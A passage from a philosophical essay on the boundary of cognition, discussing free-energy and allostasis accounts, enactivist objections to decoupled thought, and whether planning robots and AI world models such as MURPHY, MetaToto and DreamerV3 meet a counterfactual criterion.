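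Corcoran and colleagues imagine three versions of a creature resembling *E. coli* to show how regulation could develop into thought. The first expects to find food molecules on all its receptors and treats each empty receptor as an error. If the total error has fallen since the last sample, the creature keeps swimming, and if it has risen, the creature tumbles. It can't track a trend over several samples, so a chance dip in food may send it tumbling out of a rich patch. Real *E. coli* does better. According to research they cite, its chemotaxis comes close to an optimal Kalman filter, the method of combining predictions with uncertain readings that Grush used to explain motor control.

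The second creature has an internal clock and another layer of processing, which tracks slower changes. It lives in a liquid that thickens in the cold of the night, making swimming harder. At first the creature responds to the extra effort as it would to poor foraging, by tumbling more. Over time it comes to associate a certain phase of its clock with high energy use, and it shifts its most energy-intensive chemistry to the warmer hours. It will then become active at the usual time even on an unusually cold morning, because its clock influences it more than current conditions do. Like the leaves that turn before dawn, it can prepare for something that has not happened yet. But it adjusts slowly to sudden changes, as travellers do after a long flight.

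The third creature can predict what it would sense if it followed a certain plan in a certain possible world. Suppose sunlight dries out patches of food. The creature simulates tumbling in a sunny world and in a shady one, and judges which is more like its surroundings. If it is in the shade and much of the area around it is sunny, it puts up with a falling food supply for longer before it risks a tumble. Such a creature can also reconsider a past choice, keep a second plan in reserve, or act purely to find out which world it is in, as the woman does when she rings the sister.

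Corcoran and colleagues place the boundary of cognition at the third creature, the only one that calculates the expected free energy of its plans. Under their criterion, a living system is a cognitive agent only if it can form representations that are "fully detached" from its current input and use them to reduce its uncertainty. They later write that a minimally cognitive agent is a minimally counterfactual agent, which makes this ability sufficient as well as necessary.

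The first condition resembles Grush's earlier definition of cognitive agents. The second probably excludes very little, because in this theory almost everything an organism does to stay alive reduces uncertainty. It might exclude a creature whose daydreams never improved its actions.

The criterion doesn't rule out any group of organisms in advance. Corcoran and colleagues cite evidence of counterfactual processing in rodents, primates and birds of the crow family. They would also count *E. coli* as cognitive if experiments showed it seeking out information to plan its next movements, but not if simple learning or some other allostatic mechanism could explain its behaviour. They allow that the whole proposal may be mistaken. If sophisticated cognition simply emerges as allostatic regulation grows more powerful, they think it would be better to place cognition on a single scale that fades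 into metabolism.

### Do bacteria already prepare for the future?

Kiverstein and Sims propose allostatic control as the mark of the cognitive. They compare it to filling water flasks in a village before hiking into a desert. The hiker isn't thirsty yet and filling the flasks takes energy, but it prevents a much greater loss later. They argue that an organism that acts this way is already choosing actions that minimise expected free energy, and that it can do so without imagining the conditions it is preparing for.

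Their argument depends on what they mean by a model. Pezzulo and Sims distinguish having a model of the world from being one. Some walking robots, for example, have no controller. They can walk because the shape of their bodies fits the way gravity acts on them, and in this sense the robot is a model of something in its environment. Kiverstein and Sims likewise deny that an organism has to encode its generative model. They say its internal organisation "entails" the model, because this organisation has come to fit the organism's surroundings. A bacterium could then embody a model without representing any alternatives.

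Their first example is *E. coli*, bacteria that get warmer and then lose their oxygen supply when a mammal swallows them. In 2008, Tagkopoulos and colleagues found that a rise from 25 to 37 °C was enough to make the bacteria cut back aerobic respiration while they still had plenty of oxygen. The researchers then kept bacteria for many generations in conditions where warmth came before an increase in oxygen, and the bacteria stopped responding to warmth in this way. The response therefore reflects the order of events their ancestors experienced, rather than an unavoidable effect of heat on their chemistry.

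Yeast behaves similarly during brewing. Fermentation produces heat, and the next stage produces oxygen compounds that can damage cells. Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2009 that heat makes yeast switch on genes that protect it in the later stage, although these genes don't help it withstand heat and may even harm it.

The other two examples are a slime mould and a plant. In 2008, Saigusa and colleagues kept slime moulds at 26 °C and 90 per cent humidity, with three cooler, drier spells an hour apart. The moulds slowed down during each spell, and again when a fourth would have been due, although the air stayed warm and humid. After this response had faded, a single dry spell brought it back. In 1990, Novoplansky and colleagues surrounded purslane seedlings with a plastic rim 2 cm high. Part of the rim was green and filtered the light as a neighbouring plant would. The seedlings grew away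 from this part, although it shaded them only around sunrise and sunset, as if to avoid a neighbour that might later grow tall.

Kiverstein and Sims start from van Duijn and colleagues' definition of minimal cognition as the sensory control of movement, but widen it to include biochemical changes attributable to the whole organism. They need to do this because *E. coli* alters its metabolism without moving when it changes how it respires. The wider definition gives up the distinction that led van Duijn and colleagues to exclude the bacterium's switch to lactose. Kiverstein and Sims deny that they are equating life with cognition, but they also say that all organisms have some capacity for allostatic control, which on their account makes every organism cognitive.

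### Is the criterion too intellectual?

Kiverstein and Sims accuse Corcoran and colleagues of over-intellectualising cognition. Under the criterion, an organism that can learn, remember and make decisions still isn't cognitive unless it can also simulate alternatives. They have a related objection to Hohwy's own wider view that even bacteria carry out something like inference to the best explanation, which is how scientists choose between hypotheses. They say a bacterium needs to act well enough to stay alive but doesn't need a theory of its surroundings.

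The charge is more persuasive against Hohwy's view of bacteria than against the criterion, which doesn't attribute sophisticated reasoning to bacteria. Against the criterion, the charge is that the standard is too high. For decisions, this depends on what deciding means. If it means comparing options, an organism that decides already meets the criterion. If it doesn't, Kiverstein and Sims have to explain why a response to warmth is a decision. Their case on learning and memory is stronger, and resembles the objection that Clark and Grush's criterion excludes seeing and remembering.

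### Who does the calculating?

Kiverstein and Sims also use a computer simulation by Tschantz and colleagues (2020) to show that minimising expected free energy doesn't require imagination. The simulated agents had to find food by chemotaxis while learning a model of their surroundings. Such an agent can get stuck if its first samples are poor, because they produce a poor model, which leads to more poor samples. It can also waste effort learning details that don't help it find food. The agents that chose actions by expected free energy avoided both problems and learned the most useful models.

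This is good evidence that the formula is a sensible rule for an agent learning to find food, but it is not evidence that bacteria use the rule. The simulated agents calculated expected free energy because programmers had written the calculation into them. Corcoran and colleagues themselves warn that a system may behave as though it were minimising free energy without performing any such computation.

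The birthday card example shows how one might tell the difference. Suppose the woman has a neighbour who always rings before posting anything, out of habit. Both ring, and the formula describes their choices equally well. Now suppose that missing the collection would mean missing the birthday, so that the expected log preference for ringing first falls to −1.5. G for that plan rises to 0.81, which is worse than the 0.7 for posting at once, so the woman posts the card without ringing, while her neighbour still rings first.

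Rats passed this kind of test in Colwill and Rescorla's experiment with the lever and chain. None of the four cases that Kiverstein and Sims describe includes a comparable test. The bacteria lost their response to warmth when it no longer suited their environment, but only over generations. Natural selection could have produced this by favouring bacteria with a different fixed response, even if no bacterium evaluated anything. The slime mould changed its behaviour within hours, which is more impressive, but an internal rhythm set off by the dry spells would be enough to explain it.

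Kiverstein and Sims could fairly reply that they never credited bacteria with representing alternatives. But if bacteria don't evaluate plans, saying that they select the action with the lowest expected free energy describes the result of their behaviour, not how they produce it. That leaves the claim that cognition is acting in advance to protect the body's internal conditions, which is clear and can be stated without mentioning free energy.

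### A real difference, but is it the boundary?

The other objection is that Corcoran and colleagues draw an unwarranted line across a gradual progression. Kiverstein and Sims expect cognition to become more complex by degrees, and they see no reason in the free energy principle to say that it begins with counterfactual inference.

There seems to be a real break between organisms that can simulate alternatives and those that can't. Corcoran and colleagues accept that organisms may differ by degrees in how many alternatives they can simulate and how far ahead. But an organism that can't simulate any is limited to responses that evolution or its own past has already set up. It can't reject a plan based on the plan's predicted consequences.

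However, a real break need not be the boundary of cognition. A child learns to walk, then to talk, and later to read. Each step changes what she can do, but none is obviously the point at which infancy ends. Similarly, the second of the three imaginary creatures can act against the evidence of the moment because of what usually happens at that hour, while the first can't. The theory gives as much support for placing the start of cognition there.

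We can't use Godfrey-Smith's thesis to choose between these places, since all three creatures cope with a variable environment. The free energy principle doesn't settle the question either. Corcoran and colleagues say that it doesn't commit us to any view of cognition, and Kiverstein and Sims say only that it supports the biogenic approach without implying it. Corcoran and colleagues also argue that the term "proto-cognition" is obscure, because it leaves open whether a bacterium lacks some essential ingredient of cognition or merely has a weak form of it. This is a good reason to define the term or drop it, but Kiverstein and Sims avoid the problem just as well by calling the bacterium cognitive.

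Gómez-Sena, in *What Predictive Brains Inherit*, describes much the same change but holds that cognition is as old as life and that only the way organisms test possibilities has changed. The earliest tests were slow, external and irreversible, because an organism with an unsuccessful variation died. Later tests became faster and more internal, until an animal could rehearse an action using a few joules. Gómez-Sena thinks that asking when mind begins "settles nothing", and Gough also holds that both sides of this dispute answer the wrong question.

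### Does the theory describe living things correctly?

In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) object to the free energy principle as a general theory of life and mind. As enactivists, they hold that cognition consists in an organism's active engagement with its world. Many supporters of the principle present it as a mathematical version of Maturana and Varela's theory that living things produce themselves. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that this confuses self-production with persistence. A crystal forms spontaneously and keeps its structure, but it doesn't continually rebuild the processes that made it.

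They also criticise the way the principle separates an organism from its environment. It assumes a Markov blanket, a set of sensory and active states between the inside and the outside. Once we know the states of the blanket, knowing the inside adds no information about the outside, and vice versa. Some authors identify the blanket with the cell membrane. But gravity and radiation act directly on the inside of a cell, and the cell has to keep making its membrane. Di Paolo and colleagues complain that the theory simply assumes the blanket is there.

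Their main objection is to the standard mathematics' assumption that an organism settles into a non-equilibrium steady state. In such a state, the organism keeps changing and exchanging energy with its surroundings, but the probability of finding it in each possible state stays the same, much as a stable climate has the same proportion of rainy days from one decade to the next. A child who learns to walk doesn't fit this description, because she gains ways of moving that she didn't have before. For enactivists such changes are central to life, since an organism adapts partly by changing the rules that govern how it interacts with its environment.

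A defender could treat a whole lifetime as one long steady state, as Clark has suggested for insects that go through metamorphosis. Di Paolo and colleagues answer that all our activities would then be statistically routine, which doesn't fit someone learning to drive. The defender could instead say that steady states are temporary, but would then have to explain what happens between them. Di Paolo and colleagues don't claim that such an explanation is impossible, and they accept that models from the theory can be useful for particular data sets.

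The objection doesn't refute either proposed mark of the cognitive, because a rat can compare two plans, and yeast can prepare for damage, whether or not their lives as a whole have a steady state. The objection is a bigger problem for Kiverstein and Sims, whose argument relies on a principle that is supposed to hold for every living thing, than for Corcoran and colleagues, who say the principle is neutral about where cognition begins.

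*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) still lists the disputed assumptions, a non-equilibrium steady state and a Markov blanket, among the conditions of the free energy principle. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency and cites Di Paolo and colleagues, keeps the mathematics but treats Markov blankets and active inference as meaningful only after we have identified a living system by other means, such as how it maintains itself materially and controls its own processes. If the same restriction applies to cognition, active inference can help describe what a bacterium and a crow each do, but we need another reason to call either of them cognitive.

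## Is imagination really cut off from the world?

Corcoran and colleagues, like Clark and Grush, assume that a thinker can detach her thinking from her surroundings. Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that people ever do this, even when they imagine or plan. Many of these critics are enactivists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, enactivists treat even the most abstract thinking as an activity of the whole organism that unfolds over time and space. Other critics are ecological psychologists, who follow James Gibson in studying affordances, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer an animal. For example, a chair affords sitting to an adult but not to a newborn.

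### Catching the 17.30

Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, combine the two traditions. They define an affordance as a relation between an aspect of the environment and the skills available in a way of life. On this definition, many human affordances are partly social. For example, a dinner guest could drink from any glass on the table, but by convention she drinks from her own.

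One of Kiverstein and Rietveld's examples is an office worker who has to catch the 17.30 train to be home for dinner. They argue that he needs no internal stand-in for the train, even though it leaves hours from now from the other side of town. He spends the afternoon getting ready to go home, and this larger activity shapes the smaller ones nested within it, such as looking at his watch, locking his office and taking his usual route to the station. At each step he responds to something around him, and he adjusts if anything unexpected happens. They conclude that he deals with the absent train by coordinating with things that are present, so his thinking is never decoupled. In their view, planning differs from simpler cognition only in how far this coordination reaches through space and time, and our evolutionary ancestors never needed internal representations.

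This is a good description of someone following a routine, but he is coupled to his watch and not to the train. If the railway cancels the 17.30 and nobody tells him, he will still lock his office at the usual time. The example also starts after he has decided. Suppose that at lunch he wonders whether to take the 17.30 or stay for a colleague's farewell drinks and take the 19.00. His watch and his office look the same whichever train he is considering, so his surroundings can't explain the difference between the two thoughts. Kiverstein and Rietveld could say that he is ready for both, like the expert ice climber in their article, who prepares for the whole route and not just the next move. But he could be ready for both without choosing between them by their results.

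Kiverstein and Rietveld also discuss a harder case, in which the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro deliberately imagines the New Jersey house where he grew up, including the Jimi Hendrix poster on his bedroom wall. They suggest Shapiro is pretending to perceive the house. On their account, seeing a room involves being ready to act in it, and he puts himself back into that readiness without moving. They think perception involves no representations, and that re-enacting it therefore doesn't either.

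An obvious objection is that something must guide the pretence, since the poster isn't there. Someone who imagines turning a block of wood, for instance, seems to need an internal model of the block. Kiverstein and Rietveld reply that a model is useful because it varies systematically with the thing it models. They argue that a person's states of readiness already vary in this way with the affordances of her surroundings, so she needs no further internal model.

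This reply is hard to reconcile with their own definition of a representation, as a state that stands in for something absent and can be wrong about it. Shapiro's readiness to see a poster leads him to write that there was one, and he could be wrong. That readiness therefore seems to meet the definition, even if it represented nothing when he was a boy looking at the wall. In the same way, a salt cellar doesn't represent a car until someone uses it to show how an accident happened.

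### Does an absent thing need a stand-in?

In *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (2014), Degenaar and Myin leave open whether people have internal representations. They argue only that thinking about absent things gives us no special reason to believe that such representations exist.

In one of their examples, a woman has to walk around a sideboard to get through her hallway. One day somebody removes the sideboard, but she still takes the same curved path, perhaps because the light is off. Nothing about the woman has changed, so if her walk involved no representation of the sideboard before, it would be odd to say that it involves one now.

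Degenaar and Myin apply the same reasoning to mental imagery. Many scientists think imagining something is much like perceiving it. The two involve many of the same brain areas, and people imagining an object make small eye movements like those they would make when looking at it. Making random eye movements disrupts the image. If perceiving is a skilled activity that needs no representations, imagining could be a partial and mostly hidden version of the same activity. Seeing differs from imagining in that what we see changes when we move and a sudden flash grabs our attention. Degenaar and Myin think these differences in how the body engages with its surroundings could explain why we rarely mistake imagining for seeing.

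Degenaar and Myin also reject the argument from abstract properties. According to Clark, when someone recognizes very different objects as, say, stolen goods, the objects must all produce the same internal state, which represents what they have in common. Degenaar and Myin reply that pushing a small piece of iron, blowing on it or holding a magnet near it can all make it move, but the movement doesn't represent these very different causes.

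The sideboard example does show that absence alone doesn't establish a need for stand-ins. But the woman in the hallway has only one response, set by habit. Someone planning the hallway can imagine the sideboard against one wall and then the other, and work out which leaves more room. Degenaar and Myin acknowledge that imagery may differ from perception in being under a person's control, but they set this aside because an argument from control is not an argument from absence, which is fair given their aim. But the strict criterion requires a thinker to compare alternatives, and that takes this kind of control. Its defenders can therefore accept what Degenaar and Myin say about absence and still argue that comparison needs stand-ins.

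The requirement is to compare alternatives, and people who do so without stand-ins still meet it. Degenaar and Myin's argument is therefore a much bigger problem for Clark and Grush's account of how decoupled thought works than for their claim that cognition requires it.

### Judging a reach without making it

Anyone who claims that imagined action needs no representations still has to explain how it works without them. Iris van Rooij, Raoul Bongers and Pim Haselager tried to do so in *The Dynamics of Simple Prediction* (2000) and published a fuller version in 2002. They asked people to judge, without trying, whether they could reach an object with a rod.

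Fourteen people each stood with a small cylinder 75 cm beyond their farthest reach when bending forward. An experimenter handed them wooden rods from 57 to 91.5 cm long, one at a time, and they said whether they could reach the cylinder with each one. In some runs the rods got longer in steps of 1.5 cm and then shorter again. In others they got shorter first, or came in random order.

The model treats a person's judgement as a ball in a landscape with up to two valleys, one for "yes" and one for "no". The height of the landscape is

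V(x) = kx − ½x² + ¼x⁴

where x is the judgement and k controls the tilt. If k is well below zero, the only valley is "no", and if it is well above zero, the only valley is "yes". Both exist when k is between about −0.385 and 0.385, and the ball then tends to stay where it is. The tilt depends on the rod and on the person's earlier answers:

k = λ + (N_no − N_yes)S

λ increases with the length of the rod, N_no and N_yes grow as the person repeats each answer, and S reflects characteristics such as the person's attention or boredom. Each "no" therefore shifts the next judgement slightly towards "yes", and vice versa.

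Suppose λ rises from −1 for the shortest rod to 1 for the longest, in steps of 0.1, and then goes back down. If S is 0, the person changes to "yes" at 0.4 on the way up and back to "no" at −0.4 on the way down. Each answer lasts past λ = 0, an effect called hysteresis. If S is 0.1 and N_no and N_yes count the answers, repetition outweighs this tendency. The person then changes to "yes" at −0.3 and back to "no" at 0.6, each time before λ reaches 0. Van Rooij's team called this enhanced contrast.

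Two people said "yes" even to the shortest rods, so the analysis covered the other twelve. On average they changed to "yes" at 66.9 cm when the rods were getting longer, and to "no" at 70.7 cm when they were getting shorter. They actually needed a rod about 75 cm long, so they overestimated their reach. The table gives the number of runs that showed each pattern.

| Pattern | Longer, then shorter | Shorter, then longer |
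|---|---|---|
| Enhanced contrast | 37 | 29 |
| Hysteresis | 6 | 14 |
| Both changes at the same length | 3 | 3 |

The model correctly predicted the difference between the columns. Because people overestimated their reach, they usually gave more "yes" answers before the rods started getting shorter than "no" answers before the rods started getting longer. Contrast should therefore be more common in the first column. In the random runs, people tended to repeat their previous answer, which also fits the model.

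Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure S, so they tested the direction of these effects but not their size. Their equations also include the assumption that λ increases with the rod's length, but don't explain how people know roughly how far a rod will reach. A forward model could supply this estimate, and the equations would then describe how earlier answers bias what people report. The results therefore don't show whether people use an internal model.

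The task is also only partly offline. The cylinder was in view and the person was holding the rod, so only the reach was missing. Each question was about a single rod, so no one had to compare two actions.

### Is the division a mistake about time?

Ludger van Dijk and Rob Withagen object to dividing cognition into online and offline at all. In *Temporalizing agency* (2015), they trace this division to the assumption that only the present moment is real. On that assumption, a house from someone's childhood can affect her now only if some lasting internal structure represents it. They draw on Gibson and the philosopher Martin Heidegger for a different view of time, in which an agent and her world consist of coordinated motion. A tune may illustrate the idea. We hear its last note as an ending because of the notes before it, and it seems wrong to say that we hear only that note and consult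 a record of the others.

In a talk called *Moving beyond on- and offline cognition*, van Dijk and Withagen describe offline cognition as another way of coordinating with the world, not a separate type of cognition. They consider it unstable because the usual relation between agent and world falters.

However we think about time, two people in the same kitchen can imagine different doors because they have visited different flats. They must differ in some way now, and a brain injury could remove that difference. The difference might be a skill or a trace rather than a representation, so this doesn't refute van Dijk and Withagen. But they also distinguish two ways of coordinating, and the criterion requires only that distinction. The two can be told apart even though both are forms of coordination, just as walking and running can be told apart even though both are ways of getting about on foot.

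Past contact may also explain why imagination is often accurate. In *Making imagination even more embodied*, Rucińska and Gallagher (2021) discuss Joe, who imagines a new couch fitting through his front door, buys it, and finds that it doesn't fit. His imagining failed because, unlike perception, it wasn't under the control of the actual door. They argue that moving around in a place shapes how we later imagine it, which gives the world some control over our imagination. They present this as an alternative to relying only on beliefs or representations. It would explain why Joe can imagine his own hallway better than a stranger's. But his earlier walks through the door can't correct him while he is in the shop, so he is still decoupled from the door when he chooses the couch.

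### A drawing in place of a door

Clark now thinks coupled behaviour is less marginal than he once did. In their work on representation-hunger, he and Toribio had treated skills such as returning a tennis serve as a poor guide to thought about absent or abstract things. Radical embodied cognitive science, which explains cognition without mental representations, is still often accused of leaving out "real cognition". Some of its supporters have responded by explaining planning and remembering with ecological psychology and the mathematics of dynamical systems. If they succeed, they will have shown that planning doesn't need representations, but not whether catching a ball is cognition.

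In *Beyond the Flesh*, Clark argues that his earlier view confused two properties. Thought is disengaged when its target is absent, and decontextualised when it happens without rich, continuous interaction with anything nearby. Thought can be disengaged without being decontextualised. For example, a carpenter planning a barn door may lay a small stick on a rough drawing to see where a strut could go. Her thinking is disengaged because the door doesn't exist yet. But it isn't decontextualised, because she moves the stick, looks at the result and moves it again, using the same skills of eye and hand that she would use on a real door. Clark calls a stand-in like the stick and drawing a surrogate situation.

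Designers use surrogates constantly. People planning a space for young children may simulate a walk through it at a child's eye level. In *Situated imagination*, a study of architects making an art installation, van Dijk and Rietveld also deny that an individual imagines apart from any context. Clark points out that surrogates also relax time limits. A tennis player has to respond at the speed of the serve, whereas someone pushing a model car around a table can take as long as she likes. He thinks words are the most powerful surrogates.

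A surrogate can also let a thinker resist the appeal of the real thing. In a study by Sarah Boysen and colleagues, a chimpanzee saw two bowls of fruit, and the one it pointed to went to another chimpanzee. To get more fruit, it had to point to the smaller amount. The chimpanzees couldn't do this with real fruit, but they succeeded when the researchers replaced the fruit with numerals the animals had already learned.

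Clark's distinction gives "decoupled" two meanings. Thought is target-decoupled if the thinker has no current contact with what the thought is about. It is environment-decoupled if the thinker is also not interacting with anything else outside herself. If the woman planning to move the sofa drew the door on squared paper and slid a paper sofa through it, her thought would be target-decoupled but not environment-decoupled, because it would be tightly coupled to the paper.

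The strict criterion requires only target-decoupling, which weakens most of the examples above as objections to it. The watch and the architects' materials show that people stay in touch with *something* while they think about absent things, and defenders of the criterion can accept that.

Clark and Grush's version has more of a problem, because it requires decouplable *internal* states. Suppose someone could compare ways of moving furniture only by sliding paper cutouts around. She would reject one way because the paper sofa got stuck, not because anything in her head predicted that it would. Grush's 1997 definition would still include her, because it allows the model of the environment to be outside the head.

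She would still need some grasp of what the paper stands for. Judy DeLoache and colleagues let children aged two to three watch someone hide a toy under furniture in a model room, then told them that a bigger toy was in the same place in the real room. The children were worse at finding the bigger toy with a realistic model than with a flat picture, and better when the model was behind glass. DeLoache argues that the more a child can do with the model as an object, the harder it is to use it as a symbol. So interacting with a surrogate isn't enough for thinking about its target. An internal state may connect the two, though an enactivist could call the connection a skill.

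### Asleep or unable to move

If thought about absent things always depended on current interaction with the surroundings, it would stop when that interaction stopped. Dreaming is the most familiar test, because during vivid dreams most of the body's muscles are inactive and the senses have little effect on what the dreamer experiences, although the sound of an alarm clock may enter the dream. A completely paralysed person who is awake can still see and hear her surroundings, but she can't act on them. The influence goes only one way, so it isn't coupling as this debate uses the term.

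Kiverstein and Rietveld could explain the dream with Gibson's suggestion that a perceptual system, once attuned to certain patterns, can also operate without the constraint of incoming stimulation. The dreamer would be using skills from waking life. That may be right, but their account of the office worker depended on his responding to real things around him all afternoon, which a sleeper doesn't do. Van Dijk and Withagen could say that the easy shifts of scene in dreams are what we should expect when coordination with the world falters. This explanation is harder to apply to a paralysed novelist who works out a consistent plot over several months.

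The case doesn't count against Degenaar and Myin, who never claimed that imagination needs current input. If seeing a staircase doesn't require representations, they can say the same about dreaming of one. The model of reaching could also run in a sleeping brain, but no real rod would determine λ. The sleeper would have to supply a value that stood for the length of an imaginary rod, and that looks very much like a representation. Clark can accept the case because he allows for "fully offline imaginative modes", and he suggests that surrogates may have been a step towards them, both in evolution and in childhood.

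An experiment with a simulated robot suggests how thinkers might come to rely on internal states when they can't act. *Making the Environment an Informative Place* (Pezzulo and Nolfi, 2019) distinguishes two options for an agent whose current sensations aren't enough to determine what it should do. It can store the missing information internally, or it can act so that its later sensations include that information. A walker who has to turn left at the end of a long lane can remember this, or she can cross to the left-hand side and follow the hedge.

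*Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) describes a study by Beer and Williams (2015) in which a robot had to compare an object with one it had seen earlier. It did this by moving so that its relation to its environment preserved the relevant information. Its artificial neurons retained the information only when the researchers stopped it from moving while it saw the first object.

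The robot only had to remember something, so it doesn't show how a paralysed person compares two plans. But it does suggest a precaution for experiments on animals. An animal that waits facing the place where food disappeared may be using its posture as a marker. An experimenter would have to turn the animal around before letting it choose to find out whether it can keep the place in mind.

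## Do robots and AI systems that plan with internal models meet the criterion?

Clark and Grush meant their criterion as advice to roboticists. Robots are easier to judge by it than rats or ravens, because their builders know what goes on inside them. Grush's example is MURPHY, which Bartlett Mel built at the University of Illinois in the late 1980s. It consisted of a video camera pointed at a robot arm whose shoulder, elbow and wrist all turned in a single plane.

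### An arm that tries out its reaches first

The robot in *MURPHY* (Mel, 1988) learned what its arm looks like. Its camera drove a grid of 64 by 64 units, each of which responded when a white spot on the arm appeared in its part of the image. Another 273 units represented the angles of the arm's three joints. In about an hour, the arm stepped through some 4,000 of its billion possible postures, while the network linked joint units to the image units that were active at the same time. The joint units alone could then produce a rough image of the arm, even in a posture it had never taken, because the network interpolated between similar postures.

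To reach for a target, MURPHY kept its arm still and activated the joint units for a slightly different posture. If the hand in the resulting image was closer to the target, MURPHY kept the change and tried another. Once it found a posture that put the hand on the target, the arm moved to it in one step.

In *Further Explorations in Visually-Guided Reaching*, Mel added obstacles, and the program also checked whether the simulated arm overlapped them. Suppose the hand is 30 cm from the target. Bending the elbow would bring it to 24 cm but push the forearm through a box, while turning the shoulder would bring it to 27 cm and touch nothing. MURPHY rejects the first move, continues from the second, and backtracks if it reaches a dead end. It typically needed fewer than 100 simulated steps, and failed consistently only when a gap was too narrow for the size of its steps.

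Purely reactive robots, such as Brooks's Allen, have no such model. According to LibreTexts' *Reorientation without Representation*, such robots have succeeded at finding a particular corner of an arena after losing their bearings. A reactive arm could also get round many obstacles, for example by following their edges, but it would discover a dead end only by moving into it.

MURPHY, Grush's own example, rejects actions because of their predicted results, as the strict criterion requires. It does much less well on Clark and Grush's other condition, fluent action coupled to the real world, like the fielder's. MURPHY made its final move without visual correction, and Mel did not model the arm's dynamics. If somebody had moved the target during the reach, the hand would have gone to the old place. Grush notes that the image grid never combined its predictions with camera input, as a Kalman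 filter would.

Grush's description of MURPHY also differs from Mel's. According to Grush, the robot learned by reaching for targets among obstacles, and no part of its emulator corresponded to the elbow. In Mel's papers, it learned by stepping its arm through a sample of postures, and a separate set of units represented the angle of each joint. The difference matters because Grush uses MURPHY to illustrate a modal emulator, which predicts only a pattern on something like the retina. MURPHY used such a pattern to judge its moves, but it chose them in terms of joint angles. Mel compares each image unit to a lookup table that can interpolate between its entries, so something close to a lookup table can support planning, at least for an arm with three joints.

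### A floor plan and a broken leg

Toto, a robot built by Maja Matarić, found its way around a building mostly by reacting to it. Simple routines for wandering and avoiding obstacles made it follow walls, and another layer recorded the landmarks it passed and linked them in a network. People could press buttons to send it to a landmark, but only one it had already visited. Stein (1991), in *Imagination and Situated Cognition*, describes an extension called MetaToto that could also go to places it had never visited.

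MetaToto used its camera to photograph a floor plan. Its program placed the robot at a point on the plan and calculated what its sonar sensors and compass would register there. Toto's usual routines received these readings in place of real ones, and their commands changed the robot's position on the plan without turning its wheels. MetaToto built the same kind of landmark network it would have built in the corridors. The calculated readings were crude but good enough, because Toto's routines relied on rough categories such as "dangerously close".

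This is an almost literal version of Grush's idea that a cognitive agent can switch between the environment and a model of it. But MetaToto wandered through the plan just as Toto wandered through a building, and didn't use the simulation to compare actions. It could later head for a goal by spreading activation through the network, which might favour one route over another without predicting what would happen on either. Stein adds that MetaToto couldn't distinguish landmarks it had visited from those it had only simulated.

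In 2006, engineers at Cornell University described a four-legged robot that could work out the shape of its body. It made an arbitrary movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 models of itself that might explain the result. Then it searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, made that movement, and revised the models. After 16 rounds, it used the most accurate model to try out ways of walking in simulation, and performed the best one. When the engineers removed part of a leg, the robot repeated the process, produced a model with a shorter leg, and found a new way to walk.

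The robot compared alternatives both when it chose what to test and when it chose how to walk. It found the right body shape more often when it chose its tests than when it moved at random. Corcoran and colleagues gave the most advanced of their three imaginary creatures a similar ability to act purely to gain information. They would still not call the robot cognitive, since they apply their criterion only to living systems. The engineers had also supplied the physics of the simulation, so the robot had to discover only its own body.

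### Practising inside a learned world

Later systems also learn the physics. *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* defines a world model as a learnable internal representation that lets an agent predict the consequences of its actions without physical interaction. This is Craik's small-scale model implemented as a neural network. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside such a model and then use what it had learned in the actual environment.

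Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe a system called DreamerV3, which consists of three neural networks. The world model predicts what an action will lead to, the critic estimates how much reward will follow, and the actor chooses actions. In a video game, training repeats these steps:

1. The agent plays the game and stores the images, its actions and any rewards.
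2. The world model learns from this record to compress each image into a short code, and to predict the next code and reward.
3. Starting from a stored moment, the actor chooses an action and the world model predicts the result. They continue like this for 16 steps without using the game.
4. If the simulated sequence turns out better than the critic estimated, the actor becomes more likely to choose those actions. If it turns out worse, the actor becomes less likely to choose them.

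Sixteen steps is very short for a game that may last 36,000, so the critic has to estimate the rewards that come afterwards. DreamerV3 multiplies the value of a reward by 0.997 for each step of delay. A reward 1,000 steps away therefore counts for about 5 per cent of its full value, which is small but enough to learn from.

The best-known result comes from *Minecraft*, where a player must collect materials and make tools before mining a diamond. Experienced players do this in about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 found diamonds in every training run within about 100 days of game time, without any human examples. None of the other algorithms that Hafner and colleagues tested found one.

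While it plays, however, DreamerV3 chooses its actions "without lookahead". It runs its model offline only to learn. If training stopped, it would keep playing just as well but would never simulate another option. As with rats that have pressed a lever for weeks, the answer depends on whether the criterion applies to a system as a whole or to each episode of its behavior. MuZero, which DreamerV3 outperformed, is a clearer case because it searches through possible moves before choosing each one.

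Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a system called Dreamer 4 without letting it play the game, *Minecraft*. It learned from recordings, most of which didn't need to include the player's key presses and mouse movements, and then practised inside its own model. When it later played the real game, it managed to obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Machine-learning researchers call this learning from "offline data", but they mean only that the data come from a recording.

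World models attracted much more attention in 2026. *世界模型* ("World Models", 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报), lists several releases from that autumn, including Google DeepMind's Genie 4 and Nvidia's robot model GR00T 2. It also describes Motubrain 2.0, which lets a robot attempt a task after watching a video of a person doing it, without further training. In October, Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs presented H-JEPA, which raised the success rate for planning in a simulated maze from 18 to 73 per cent. Models of this family predict abstract features of a scene instead of every pixel, so they can leave out irrelevant detail.

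The same article reports a classification by Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues at World Labs. Renderers produce images, simulators produce shapes and physical states, and planners produce actions. Only planners might meet the criterion by themselves. A renderer may show convincingly what would happen if someone turned left, but someone else has to want to know and decide whether to turn, just as Grush's flight simulator needs a pilot.

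### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found evidence that the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhyming couplets, even though language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. They examined the model's internal activity while it wrote a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it" and whose second ended with "rabbit". Before the model had written any of the second line, its activity already represented "rabbit" and another possible ending, "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended with "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

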